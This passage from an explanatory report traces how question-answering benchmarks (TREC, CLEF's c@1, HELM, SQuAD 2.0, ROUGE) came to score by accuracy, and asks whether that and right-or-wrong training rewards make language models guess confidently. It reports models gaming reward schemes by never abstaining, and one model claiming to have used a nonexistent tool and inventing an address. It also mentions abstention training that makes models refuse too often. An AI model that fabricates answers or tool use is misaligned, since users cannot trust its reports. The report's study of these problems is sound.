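Voorhees had checked whether this made the results unreliable. Three assessors judged every response independently, and she compared the ranking of systems under each assessor's judgments with the official ranking. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement averaged 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the number of right answers. Plain counting was slightly more stable, but both were above 0.9, which she considered acceptable.

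TREC still dropped the measure the next year. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for 2003, the main task now mixed factoid questions, which ask for a single fact, with list and definition questions, and combined a separate score for each type. The main score for factoid questions became accuracy, a change that Teufel calls "surprisingly simple".

Neither Teufel nor Peñas and Rodrigo report why the organisers chose accuracy. They may have chosen it partly because it was easier to combine with the scores for lists and definitions. They must have had other reasons too, since a confidence-weighted score for the factoid questions would also have run from 0 to 1 and could have gone into the same average.

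The next year's results show the effect of the change. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports the best factoid run from each of the ten leading groups. IBM's run never responded NIL, although 22 of the 230 questions had no answer in the collection. It got 31.3% right and tied for fifth place. The organisers still published how well each system recognised unanswerable questions, but in separate columns. The factoid score gave no credit to a system that declined because it was unsure.

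### c@1 and the value of a blank

Europe had a similar series of evaluations, the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), whose question-answering track also adopted accuracy. In a 2004 pilot task, CLEF researchers tried a measure called K1, for which systems gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The score was the total confidence of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions. A confidence of 0 counted as no answer.

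K1 penalised confident errors, but it didn't encourage systems to report their confidence honestly. A system that states confidence s in an answer with probability p of being right earns s(2p − 1) on average. It scores best by stating 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 otherwise, so a system that is 60% sure should claim certainty. Peñas and Rodrigo object instead that K1's final value is difficult to interpret, and suggest that this could explain why researchers preferred accuracy.

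Their own measure, c@1, needs no stated confidence. A system only has to leave some questions blank. With n questions, of which it answers R correctly and leaves U blank, its score is

c@1 = (1/n) × (R + U × R/n).

Each unanswered question earns partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy. A system that answers everything scores its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing scores 0. Peñas and Rodrigo rejected using the share of attempted questions answered correctly, because a system could then get a perfect score by answering one easy question and skipping the rest.

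They applied c@1 to 44 runs from CLEF's 2009 evaluation, which had 500 questions. Two pairs of runs show the difference.

| Run | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icia091ro | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| uaic092ro | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| loga092de | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| base092de | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first run had an accuracy of 0.474 and left 21.4% of the questions blank, which adds 0.474 × 0.214, or about 0.10, to its c@1 score. In the second pair, c@1 reverses the accuracy ranking because the run "loga092de" got two fewer questions right than the other run but 81 fewer wrong.

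c@1 also avoids the problem of the model that never answers, which beat both OpenAI models in the SimpleQA example at a penalty of 1. With 22% right and 52% abstentions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 33 out of 100 on c@1, against 24 for o4-mini and 0 for permanent silence.

Its weakness is that the incentive to abstain depends on how good the system already is. Answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds roughly

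(R/n)/(1 + U/n).

This threshold is about 39% for the first run in the table and 14% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would still gain from many answers that are probably wrong. A system with 90% accuracy and no blanks, however, should skip any question on which it is less than about 90% sure. A hospital would presumably want the weaker system to be at least as careful as the stronger one.

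Peñas and Rodrigo make a similar complaint about the net score, which deducts a point for each error. They show that it ranks systems in the same order as accuracy plus half a point for every blank. They ask why a blank should be worth half a point, and why it should be worth the same for every system. Both an error penalty and c@1 contain a judgment about how bad errors are, but in c@1 the judgment is implicit in a threshold that moves with the system's accuracy.

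In Peñas and Rodrigo's tests on random halves of the questions, c@1 was about as stable as accuracy, so unreliability doesn't explain why it failed to spread. c@1 separated 58.4% of pairs of systems with 95% confidence, compared with 55.0% for accuracy.

c@1 didn't become the norm, and no documented decision to abandon it explains why. The reading-comprehension datasets that shaped later language models came from other research groups, which chose their own scores. Some of these datasets did give credit for not answering, such as SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, which included questions that a system should leave unanswered. But none of the ten benchmarks in the meta-evaluation by Kalai and colleagues uses c@1.

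### Calibration beside accuracy in HELM

The largest attempt to broaden the main results reported for language models came from Stanford. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that benchmarks should measure more than accuracy. Their project, HELM, also covered calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

For calibration they used the expected calibration error. This sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

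ECE = Σ (size of group/n) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it is 50% confident and gets 20 right, which is 50%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

Like the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, this figure informed readers but did not remove the reward for guessing. A developer who wanted to top the accuracy ranking could ignore the calibration column.

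HELM's later leaderboards gave calibration even less weight. HELM Lite, a shorter version from late 2023, focused on how well models performed the tasks. HELM Capabilities, the flagship ranking that Kalai and colleagues examined, has the same focus, and none of its five main scores measures calibration.

It isn't clear why calibration lost its place. One practical obstacle is that HELM's method of measuring it needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and several companies that sell access to models don't disclose them. Humanity's Last Exam got around this by asking each model to state its confidence.

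### Why accuracy prevailed

The extra work of scoring confidence explains little of what happened at TREC and CLEF. Most of the work was human judgment. For the 2002 track, three assessors each read 15,948 responses. Once responses had been judged, the confidence-weighted score needed only their order, and c@1 needed only a count of blanks. The extra work matters more for some measures of confidence in language models. For example, the consistency check that Wei and colleagues ran on SimpleQA took 100 times as many responses as an accuracy score would.

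The wish to compare new results with earlier ones is also a weak explanation for TREC, which used three different main measures between 1999 and 2003. NIST was evidently willing to give up that comparison. The explanation is stronger for language models, whose developers want to compare new scores with those their rivals have already published.

Systems may not have been able to judge their own answers well enough, though the evidence from TREC is mixed. Teufel notes that only five systems in 2001 were right more than a quarter of the time when they responded NIL, and that later years were similar. But in the 2002 runs, some systems could rank their answers usefully. Almost all took account of the type of question, since some types are easier than others, and a few groups used questions from earlier years to learn which features predicted a right answer.

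Peñas and Rodrigo think that the use of accuracy also affected how systems were built. Accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so researchers had little reason to build components that check answers before returning them. Most systems at the time found passages, extracted candidate answers and then ranked them. If each step works 80% of the time, all three work only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). A component that could reject a bad answer and make the system search again would have helped. Peñas and Rodrigo see this idea in IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who answers wrongly loses the value of the question.

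The best-documented reason accuracy became the usual score is its simplicity. Peñas and Rodrigo argue against accuracy but call it the simplest and most intuitive measure, and they say K1 failed because it was hard to interpret. Epoch AI gave much the same reason for preferring accuracy to Google's F-score.

But the net score is nearly as simple, and it didn't become the norm either. Any score that rewards leaving questions blank also requires someone to decide what a blank is worth compared with an error. TREC, Peñas and Rodrigo, and the designers of K1 all decided differently, and each choice was open to objection. Accuracy involves such a decision too, because it treats an error as no worse than a blank. But once accuracy was the convention, researchers rarely had to defend that choice.

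## Do benchmark scores really make models overconfident?

Most prominent benchmarks reward guessing, but that doesn't show that they cause models to guess. A score affects a model only when someone uses it to choose training data, set a reward or decide which version to release. Companies make most of these decisions and publish little about how they make them.

Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it. The evidence from other work is much stronger for some steps than for others.

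### The steps from a score to a guess

The simplest way benchmark scores can make models overconfident is through selection. While training a model, a developer saves many versions of it, called checkpoints, and tries different mixtures of data and different training methods. If the developer always keeps whatever scores best on accuracy, the versions kept will tend to guess more, even if nobody intended that, because guessing raises accuracy.

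Binary grading can also be part of training. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. If the tasks resemble benchmark questions and only a right answer earns a reward, training uses the same scoring rule as the benchmark.

Researchers may also decide which methods to keep developing based on benchmark scores. A team might drop a method that makes a model hallucinate less if it also lowers the model's accuracy on the main benchmarks.

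The idea that laboratories use benchmark scores to choose which model to release is mostly an inference. They publish the scores of the model they released, but rarely the scores of the checkpoints they rejected or the rule they used to choose. They probably consider the scores they put at the top of their announcements, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight they give accuracy relative to cost, speed, safety tests and the opinions of staff who try the model.

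Right-or-wrong rewards are well documented in open research. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning use them. It is less clear that leaderboards are the reason. A program can easily check a numerical answer, which is a good reason to use such rewards whatever the leaderboards do, and benchmark designers like checkable answers for the same reason. If convenience explains both, changing how leaderboards score answers might not affect training. Ravikumar accepts a version of this point. He separates the rewards used in training from the selection of finished models, and expects benchmark reform to affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data, as is the case with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

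There is evidence that methods for reducing errors can also lower accuracy, but not that laboratories have dropped methods for this reason. A simple consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models reduced errors and also lowered accuracy. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a new way to train models to abstain, reports that earlier methods with an explicit option to abstain reduced hallucinations but made models refuse too often and lowered their accuracy. Neither source names a laboratory that dropped such a method.

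At least one case counts against the theory that benchmark scores make models overconfident. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answers fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini when the prompt contains only the question. In exchange for the lower score, it makes far fewer errors. The case doesn't refute the theory, because SimpleQA is not among the most watched tests and GPT-5-mini may have scored higher on those that are.

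### How a right-or-wrong reward treats "I don't know"

The effect on training is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times. In the simplest version of GRPO, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A = r − (average r in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. We can compare a right-or-wrong reward with one that deducts a point for an error by imagining a model that answers a hard question eight times.

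| Response | Times given | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.125 | +0.5 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages "I don't know" and a falsehood equally in any group of answers, because both earn 0. The group's average reward can't be below 0, so an abstention never has a positive advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the questions it should most clearly decline.

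With the penalty, training makes abstaining more likely whenever the group's wrong answers outnumber its right ones. This works only if the model sometimes abstains, because training can only reinforce responses the model gives.

The scoring arithmetic shows the direction of the pressure but not its size, and a model's other training may push the opposite way. Finding out whether benchmark scores actually make models overconfident therefore takes an experiment.

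### Training the same model with two rewards

Damani and colleagues trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 examples, so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

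One copy received the usual right-or-wrong reward. Another had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer, and its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to check probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

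The researchers then asked every copy to state its confidence and measured calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, using HELM's formula. They tested each copy on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, including SimpleQA and GPQA.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
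| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the unfamiliar tests but better on HotpotQA. A model that claims to be 100% sure of every answer has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63.0% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. Both errors match the table, so the copy trained with this reward was probably claiming near-certainty about almost everything. Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA because it got more answers right, while its stated confidence was no lower than before.

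The base model was also overconfident. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so the base model's average was at most about 93% on both sets of tests, which is already very high for a model that was right about half the time or less. So right-or-wrong rewards did not create the overconfidence in this experiment, but they removed the little doubt that remained. The other reward removed most of the overconfidence on the training task and about half of it elsewhere.

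The copy with the right-or-wrong reward had no practice at stating its confidence, because the researchers asked for it only at the test. This could explain part of the gap between the two copies. The wording of the prompt isn't the explanation, since giving this copy the longer prompt that told the other one to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The experiment also doesn't measure abstention directly, because it scores stated confidence and gives the model no credit for leaving a question blank.

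The table also shows how selecting models by accuracy might worsen calibration. A developer who compared the two trained copies only on HotpotQA accuracy would choose the right-or-wrong reward, gaining 0.9 points but getting a calibration error of 0.37 instead of 0.03. When the researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the right-or-wrong reward won by only 0.2 points, 72.9% to 72.7%, and its calibration error was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the calibration reward. However, the same developer would choose the calibration reward based on the average of the six unfamiliar tests in the table.

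Margins this small suggest that accuracy barely depends on stated confidence. A model that says "Lyon, 40% sure" still scores the point if the answer is Lyon, whereas one that says "I don't know" cannot. Accuracy scoring therefore gives developers a reason to remove abstentions. The criticism is weaker for calibration, which accuracy scoring merely gives them no reason to improve.

### Newer experiments with rewards

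Later work supports the finding that right-or-wrong rewards push confidence up. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on a competition for American school students. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. When confidence is high for nearly every answer, users can't use it to identify the doubtful ones.

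*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) comes closest to showing that the choice of reward can make a model either more or less confident. It describes a range of rewards, from those designed to favour underconfidence to those designed to favour overconfidence. The trained models tended to show the bias that their reward favoured, relative to models trained with other rewards in the range. If overconfidence came entirely from some other source, changing the reward should have made little difference.

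Researchers have also begun to penalize errors in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier systems that reward a right answer, give nothing for an abstention and deduct a fixed amount for an error. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. Developers can therefore change their training rewards before leaderboards change, though a model trained this way may lose points on current leaderboards.

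Researchers disagree about how many points it would lose. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from their calibration reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods do lower accuracy, and *KARL* reports the same of methods that train abstention. The October 2026 paper on confidence targets reports that its own method largely preserves general capabilities. Each of these papers promotes a new method, and researchers promoting a new method have an incentive to find fault with the old ones. The size of the loss matters because the idea that accuracy scores eliminate better methods depends on those methods lowering accuracy.

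The Qwen models in the two experiments were also small compared with those that lead the rankings, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Large developers combine many kinds of reward in training, and their models may respond differently.

### School mathematics and imaginary tools

If right-or-wrong rewards make a model reluctant to decline, that reluctance might carry over to tasks unrelated to the training. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Its benchmark gives a model tasks that need a software tool, such as looking up the current time in a town. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

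Models often respond as if they can do tasks they can't. When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool that didn't exist, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained this kind of model on GSM8K with GRPO and tested successive checkpoints. As the model got better at mathematics, it also invented or misused tools more often, although the training had involved no tools. They show the rise in a graph without giving the figures. Ravikumar attributes it to the reward. A GSM8K answer earns a point only if the number matches, so in his explanation the model learns to always produce a number, and then also answers questions it should decline.

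A second experiment makes this explanation less certain. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on tool-using tasks in two ways, with the same data and reward. One version had to reason in writing before acting, while the other acted immediately.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
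| Acting at once | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The two trained models should have ended up about equally bad if the reward were the whole cause, but they did not. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, and less with reinforcement learning in general. Their other comparisons support this. For example, turning on Qwen3-32B's optional reasoning mode raised the rate with no tool from 5.1% to 8.8% in the same trained model.

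Ravikumar's explanation could still be right. The model that reasoned first also learned far more from the reward. Its score on the training task rose by 0.23, about four times the other model's 0.06, so the same reward may simply have affected it more. But its hallucination rate with no tool rose by 55 points, about eight times the other model's 7, which suggests that reasoning itself contributed to the increase. Rewarding the model during reasoning training for admitting that no tool exists would help to separate the effects of the reward and the reasoning, but Yin and colleagues didn't try that.

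They then tried to repair the worst model by training it to prefer honest admissions over invented tools, and correct tool use over needless refusals. Its hallucination rate with no tool fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on the original task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. A team that watched only the task score would have rejected the repair. An instruction not to use tools that were not provided lowered the hallucination rate only to 87.5%.

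Inventing a tool is a different kind of error from getting a birthday wrong. The grader in this experiment also counted a direct answer as a hallucination, because the model couldn't have known the answer without the tool. Ravikumar cites a broader test, AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets. Reasoning training worsened abstention on it by 24% on average, but that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

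### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues themselves offer one of the strongest rival explanations. In the first half of their *Nature* paper, they argue that the way models learn from text would lead them to produce falsehoods even without leaderboards.

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some facts appear in that text many times, such as the capital of France, while others appear only once, such as the birthday of someone mentioned only in a local obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that the facts that appear only once set a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true.

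The argument rests on Alan Turing's idea for estimating the chance of seeing something new. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird will be from a new species is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of those in fresh text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state unseen birthdays about as often as the text does, with only a one in 365 chance of getting each one right.

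Kalai and colleagues make this rigorous by treating a birthday that isn't in the training data as if it were drawn at random after training. This changes nothing, because the training data contain no information about that date. No method of training can anticipate a date that hasn't been drawn yet.

The bound itself is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once), m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a floor of 18% minus δ.

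The theorem's floor on errors applies only when δ is small. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ is large because it abstains far more often than the training text does. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, can therefore push errors below the floor.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in very simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate climbed from about 0 to about 50%, roughly in a straight line. They could also reduce hallucination by up to 40% by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately made the model miscalibrated. (The journal that published the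 study lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not a test at arm's length.)

The theory doesn't account for every error. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would.

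Pretraining would thus produce errors on rare facts under any scoring rule, and a leaderboard that penalised errors would not teach a model more of those facts. But this explains errors in general, and overconfidence is more specific. A pretrained model that gives each of 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. Its probabilities reflect its uncertainty, even if the sentence it generates sounds certain. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, and the singleton bound doesn't explain why it so often fails to.

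### The preference for confident answers

Post-training has a source of overconfidence that doesn't involve benchmarks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to score highly on it. If people prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the assistant will learn to sound confident. This could happen on requests with no right answer, such as advice or essays, and it could affect the tone of every reply as well as whether the assistant replies at all.

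Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for this bias in two steps. They first asked publicly available models, from before and after training on preferences, to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before this training but were mostly near the top of the scale after it.

They then tested the reward models separately. They made two copies of an answer, identical except for an added confidence rating, which was between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. Any difference in reward therefore had to come from the rating. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high rating, even when the dataset marked the answer as the worse of a pair and a low rating would have been more appropriate.

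Leng and colleagues also tested the suspected cause by changing it. They adjusted a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train assistants. Calibration improved over ordinary preference training without any leaderboard having to penalize errors, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. For one model tested on GSM8K, calibration error fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73.

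This is good evidence about reward models but weaker evidence about people. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no confidence ratings, so these models were scoring an unfamiliar kind of text. They may have given "Confidence: 9" higher scores because high numbers tend to go with good things, not because human raters preferred certainty in the training data. To test people, an experimenter would have to show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, and compare raters who know the correct answer with those who don't.

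Preference training can also discourage overconfidence. *KARL* describes a line of research in which the training pairs rank abstaining above hallucinating. So if preference training makes models overconfident, the cause is the preferences developers collect, which they can change.

The two explanations also overlap. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary preference training made calibration worse while generally improving accuracy. A developer who judged the result by accuracy alone would keep it. Raters or reward models could then cause the overconfidence, while the reliance on accuracy scores could explain why nobody corrected it. LMArena also ranks models by users' preferences, so a preference for confident answers could influence models through a leaderboard too.

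### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions about where overconfidence should appear and what should reduce it.

| Proposed cause | Where it should show most | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in rewards and selection | After reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks | Penalising errors when training and choosing models |
| Pretraining on rare facts | Before post-training, on facts that appear once | Repeating the facts in training, or training the model to abstain |
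| Preference for confidence | After preference training, even on requests with no right answer | Reward models that favour confidence only in good answers |
| Reasoning | When a model reasons before it acts | Turning reasoning off, or rewarding admissions during reasoning training |

Two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor, got similar shares of SimpleQA questions right, but o4-mini got almost three times as many wrong. Rare facts don't explain this difference well, since the two models seem to know about equally many of the answers. Neither does reasoning, because both are reasoning models. Some decision in post-training probably caused the difference, but we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI changed the rewards, the preference data or both.

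An experiment could separate these possible causes. Researchers would make four copies of one pretrained model. They would train two with right-or-wrong rewards and two with rewards that include a penalty for errors. Within each pair, one copy would also learn from an ordinary reward model and the other from one corrected as Leng and colleagues describe. The researchers would then ask all four about facts grouped by how often each appears in the training data.

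If right-or-wrong rewards are the main cause, the error penalty should reduce confident errors whichever reward model a copy learned from. If the preference for confidence matters more, correcting the reward model should account for most of the reduction. Rare facts should remain the hardest for all four copies, but a copy that has learned to abstain should get fewer of them wrong.

This would test the effect of training rewards, but leaderboards mainly affect which models are selected. To test selection, a laboratory could take a pool of checkpoints from one project, choose the best by accuracy and the best by net score, and compare how often the two give wrong answers to ordinary users' questions. This would cost little, since the checkpoints already exist. If both rules led to much the same choice, a new leaderboard scoring rule would have little effect through the choice of which checkpoint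 to release, and would have to work by changing how developers train.

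## In which past cases did a benchmark shape the models built for it?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from cases in which researchers or companies built models with one particular score in mind. Reading comprehension, news summarisation and general chat each had a score that most people in the field followed. The cases differ in how clearly the score explains what developers did, and in how much they involved overconfidence.

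### SQuAD 2.0 and questions without answers

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gives a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it. In version 1.1 the paragraph always contained the answer, and the system had to pick out the right words. The main scores were the share of answers that exactly matched a human's and an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The Stanford researchers who made the dataset also ran its leaderboard.

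A system could do well on this test without checking that the paragraph answered the question. If the question asked for a company, the system could return whichever company seemed most closely related. By 2018 some systems had passed the human score for exact matches. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) traced the lack of checking partly to the guarantee that the paragraph contained an answer. The final versions of TriviaQA and NewsQA also left out unanswerable questions that had come up during data collection.

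Rajpurkar and his colleagues instead paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that looked answerable from a given paragraph but weren't. One such paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

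SQuAD 2.0 mixed these questions with the old ones, and its test set has roughly equal numbers of each. Declining to answer scores 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Test-taker | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system tested (DocQA + ELMo) | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| A system that always declines | 0 | 48.9 |

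The same design scored 66.3 on the new version after the researchers retrained it with tens of thousands of unanswerable questions. A system that never declined to answer would have done far worse. If it kept its 85.8 on the answerable questions, about half the total, and got nothing on the rest, it would score about 44, which is less than a system that declined every question. Developers who wanted to stay near the top therefore had to build systems that could decline to answer.

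The systems in the 2018 paper estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and declined to answer when the estimate passed a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues set each system's threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of practice questions. This is unusually direct evidence that a score shaped behaviour, because the researchers used the score to decide how readily a system would decline.

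Question-answering systems could already decline to answer before SQuAD 2.0. The designs tested on it dated from 2017 and had a "no answer" option. They also coped quite well with easier unanswerable questions, which a program had made by swapping names and numbers in existing ones. The best system scored 89.6 on a test that included those, against 67.6 on the comparable part of SQuAD 2.0. Then, in 2018, a well-known leaderboard began to reward systems for declining when a tempting wrong answer was available.

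Later systems scored much higher on the new test. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a review of such datasets, describes work from 2019 in which researchers generated extra unanswerable questions and used them to train a system based on BERT, Google's pretrained model. The system reached an F1 score of 83. Some of the gain of nearly 17 points probably came from BERT being a better reader in general, and a single F1 score can't separate that from better judgment about when to decline. But the extra training data was meant only to teach the system to recognise questions it shouldn't answer.

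Researchers also began to describe the task differently. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) divides reading comprehension with unanswerable questions into two tasks, detecting whether the passage contains an answer and then finding it. It uses SQuAD 2.0 as the representative dataset. Two later datasets, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, also contain unanswerable questions, and *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines 800 of them to find out why they have no answer.

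This case supports the view of Kalai and colleagues that changing an established test changes models. The Stanford team released the unanswerable questions as the next version of a dataset on which many groups already competed, rather than as a separate test of honesty that others could ignore. They also made the new version the main test on the official leaderboard.

However, SQuAD 2.0 rewards a system for noticing that an answer is missing from the page, which is narrower than admitting doubt. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable and p the probability that the system's candidate answer is right. Declining earns u on average and answering earns p, counting exact matches only, so the system should answer whenever

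p > u.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system's answer is right (p), a 20% chance that the paragraph has no answer (u), and a 50% chance that the paragraph has an answer but the system has picked the wrong one. The system should answer, although it will be wrong 70% of the time. If the system is certain that the paragraph contains an answer, u is 0 and any guess is worth making, as under binary grading.

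The lesson also didn't settle the matter for chatbots, which often answer from memory with no paragraph to check. Five years after SQuAD 2.0, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced a new test for them, with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones, some of which came from SQuAD.

### ROUGE and invented facts

Summarisation researchers went on using a score that ignored factual errors. ROUGE, which dates from 2003, compares a system's summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. In its F1 form,

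ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words/(words in summary + words in reference).

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the report", and a system isn't sure which day it was.

| Summary | Words shared | Words in summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned on Monday after the report | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| The minister resigned on Friday after the report | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| The minister resigned after the report | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |

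The system scores best under ROUGE by naming a day. Even the wrong day scores slightly higher than no day, because the word "on" still earns credit. ROUGE doesn't check the summary against the original article, so an invented "Friday" counts as one unmatched word and is penalized no more than a harmless synonym.

No single organization ran a leaderboard for summarization. Researchers compared their ROUGE scores on shared datasets such as XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 of these articles and had three trained annotators check each summary for anything the article didn't support. They counted a summary as containing unsupported content only if there was at least one word that all three annotators had marked.

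| Source of summary | ROUGE-1 | Contained unsupported content | Fully supported, or judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists (the reference) | – | 76.9% | not tested |

Unsupported content can be correct, as when a summary adds a true fact that the article leaves out. But Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the content that systems added from outside the article was wrong. In one example, the article reported that the Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. PtGen's summary stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above PtGen's average of 30.0.

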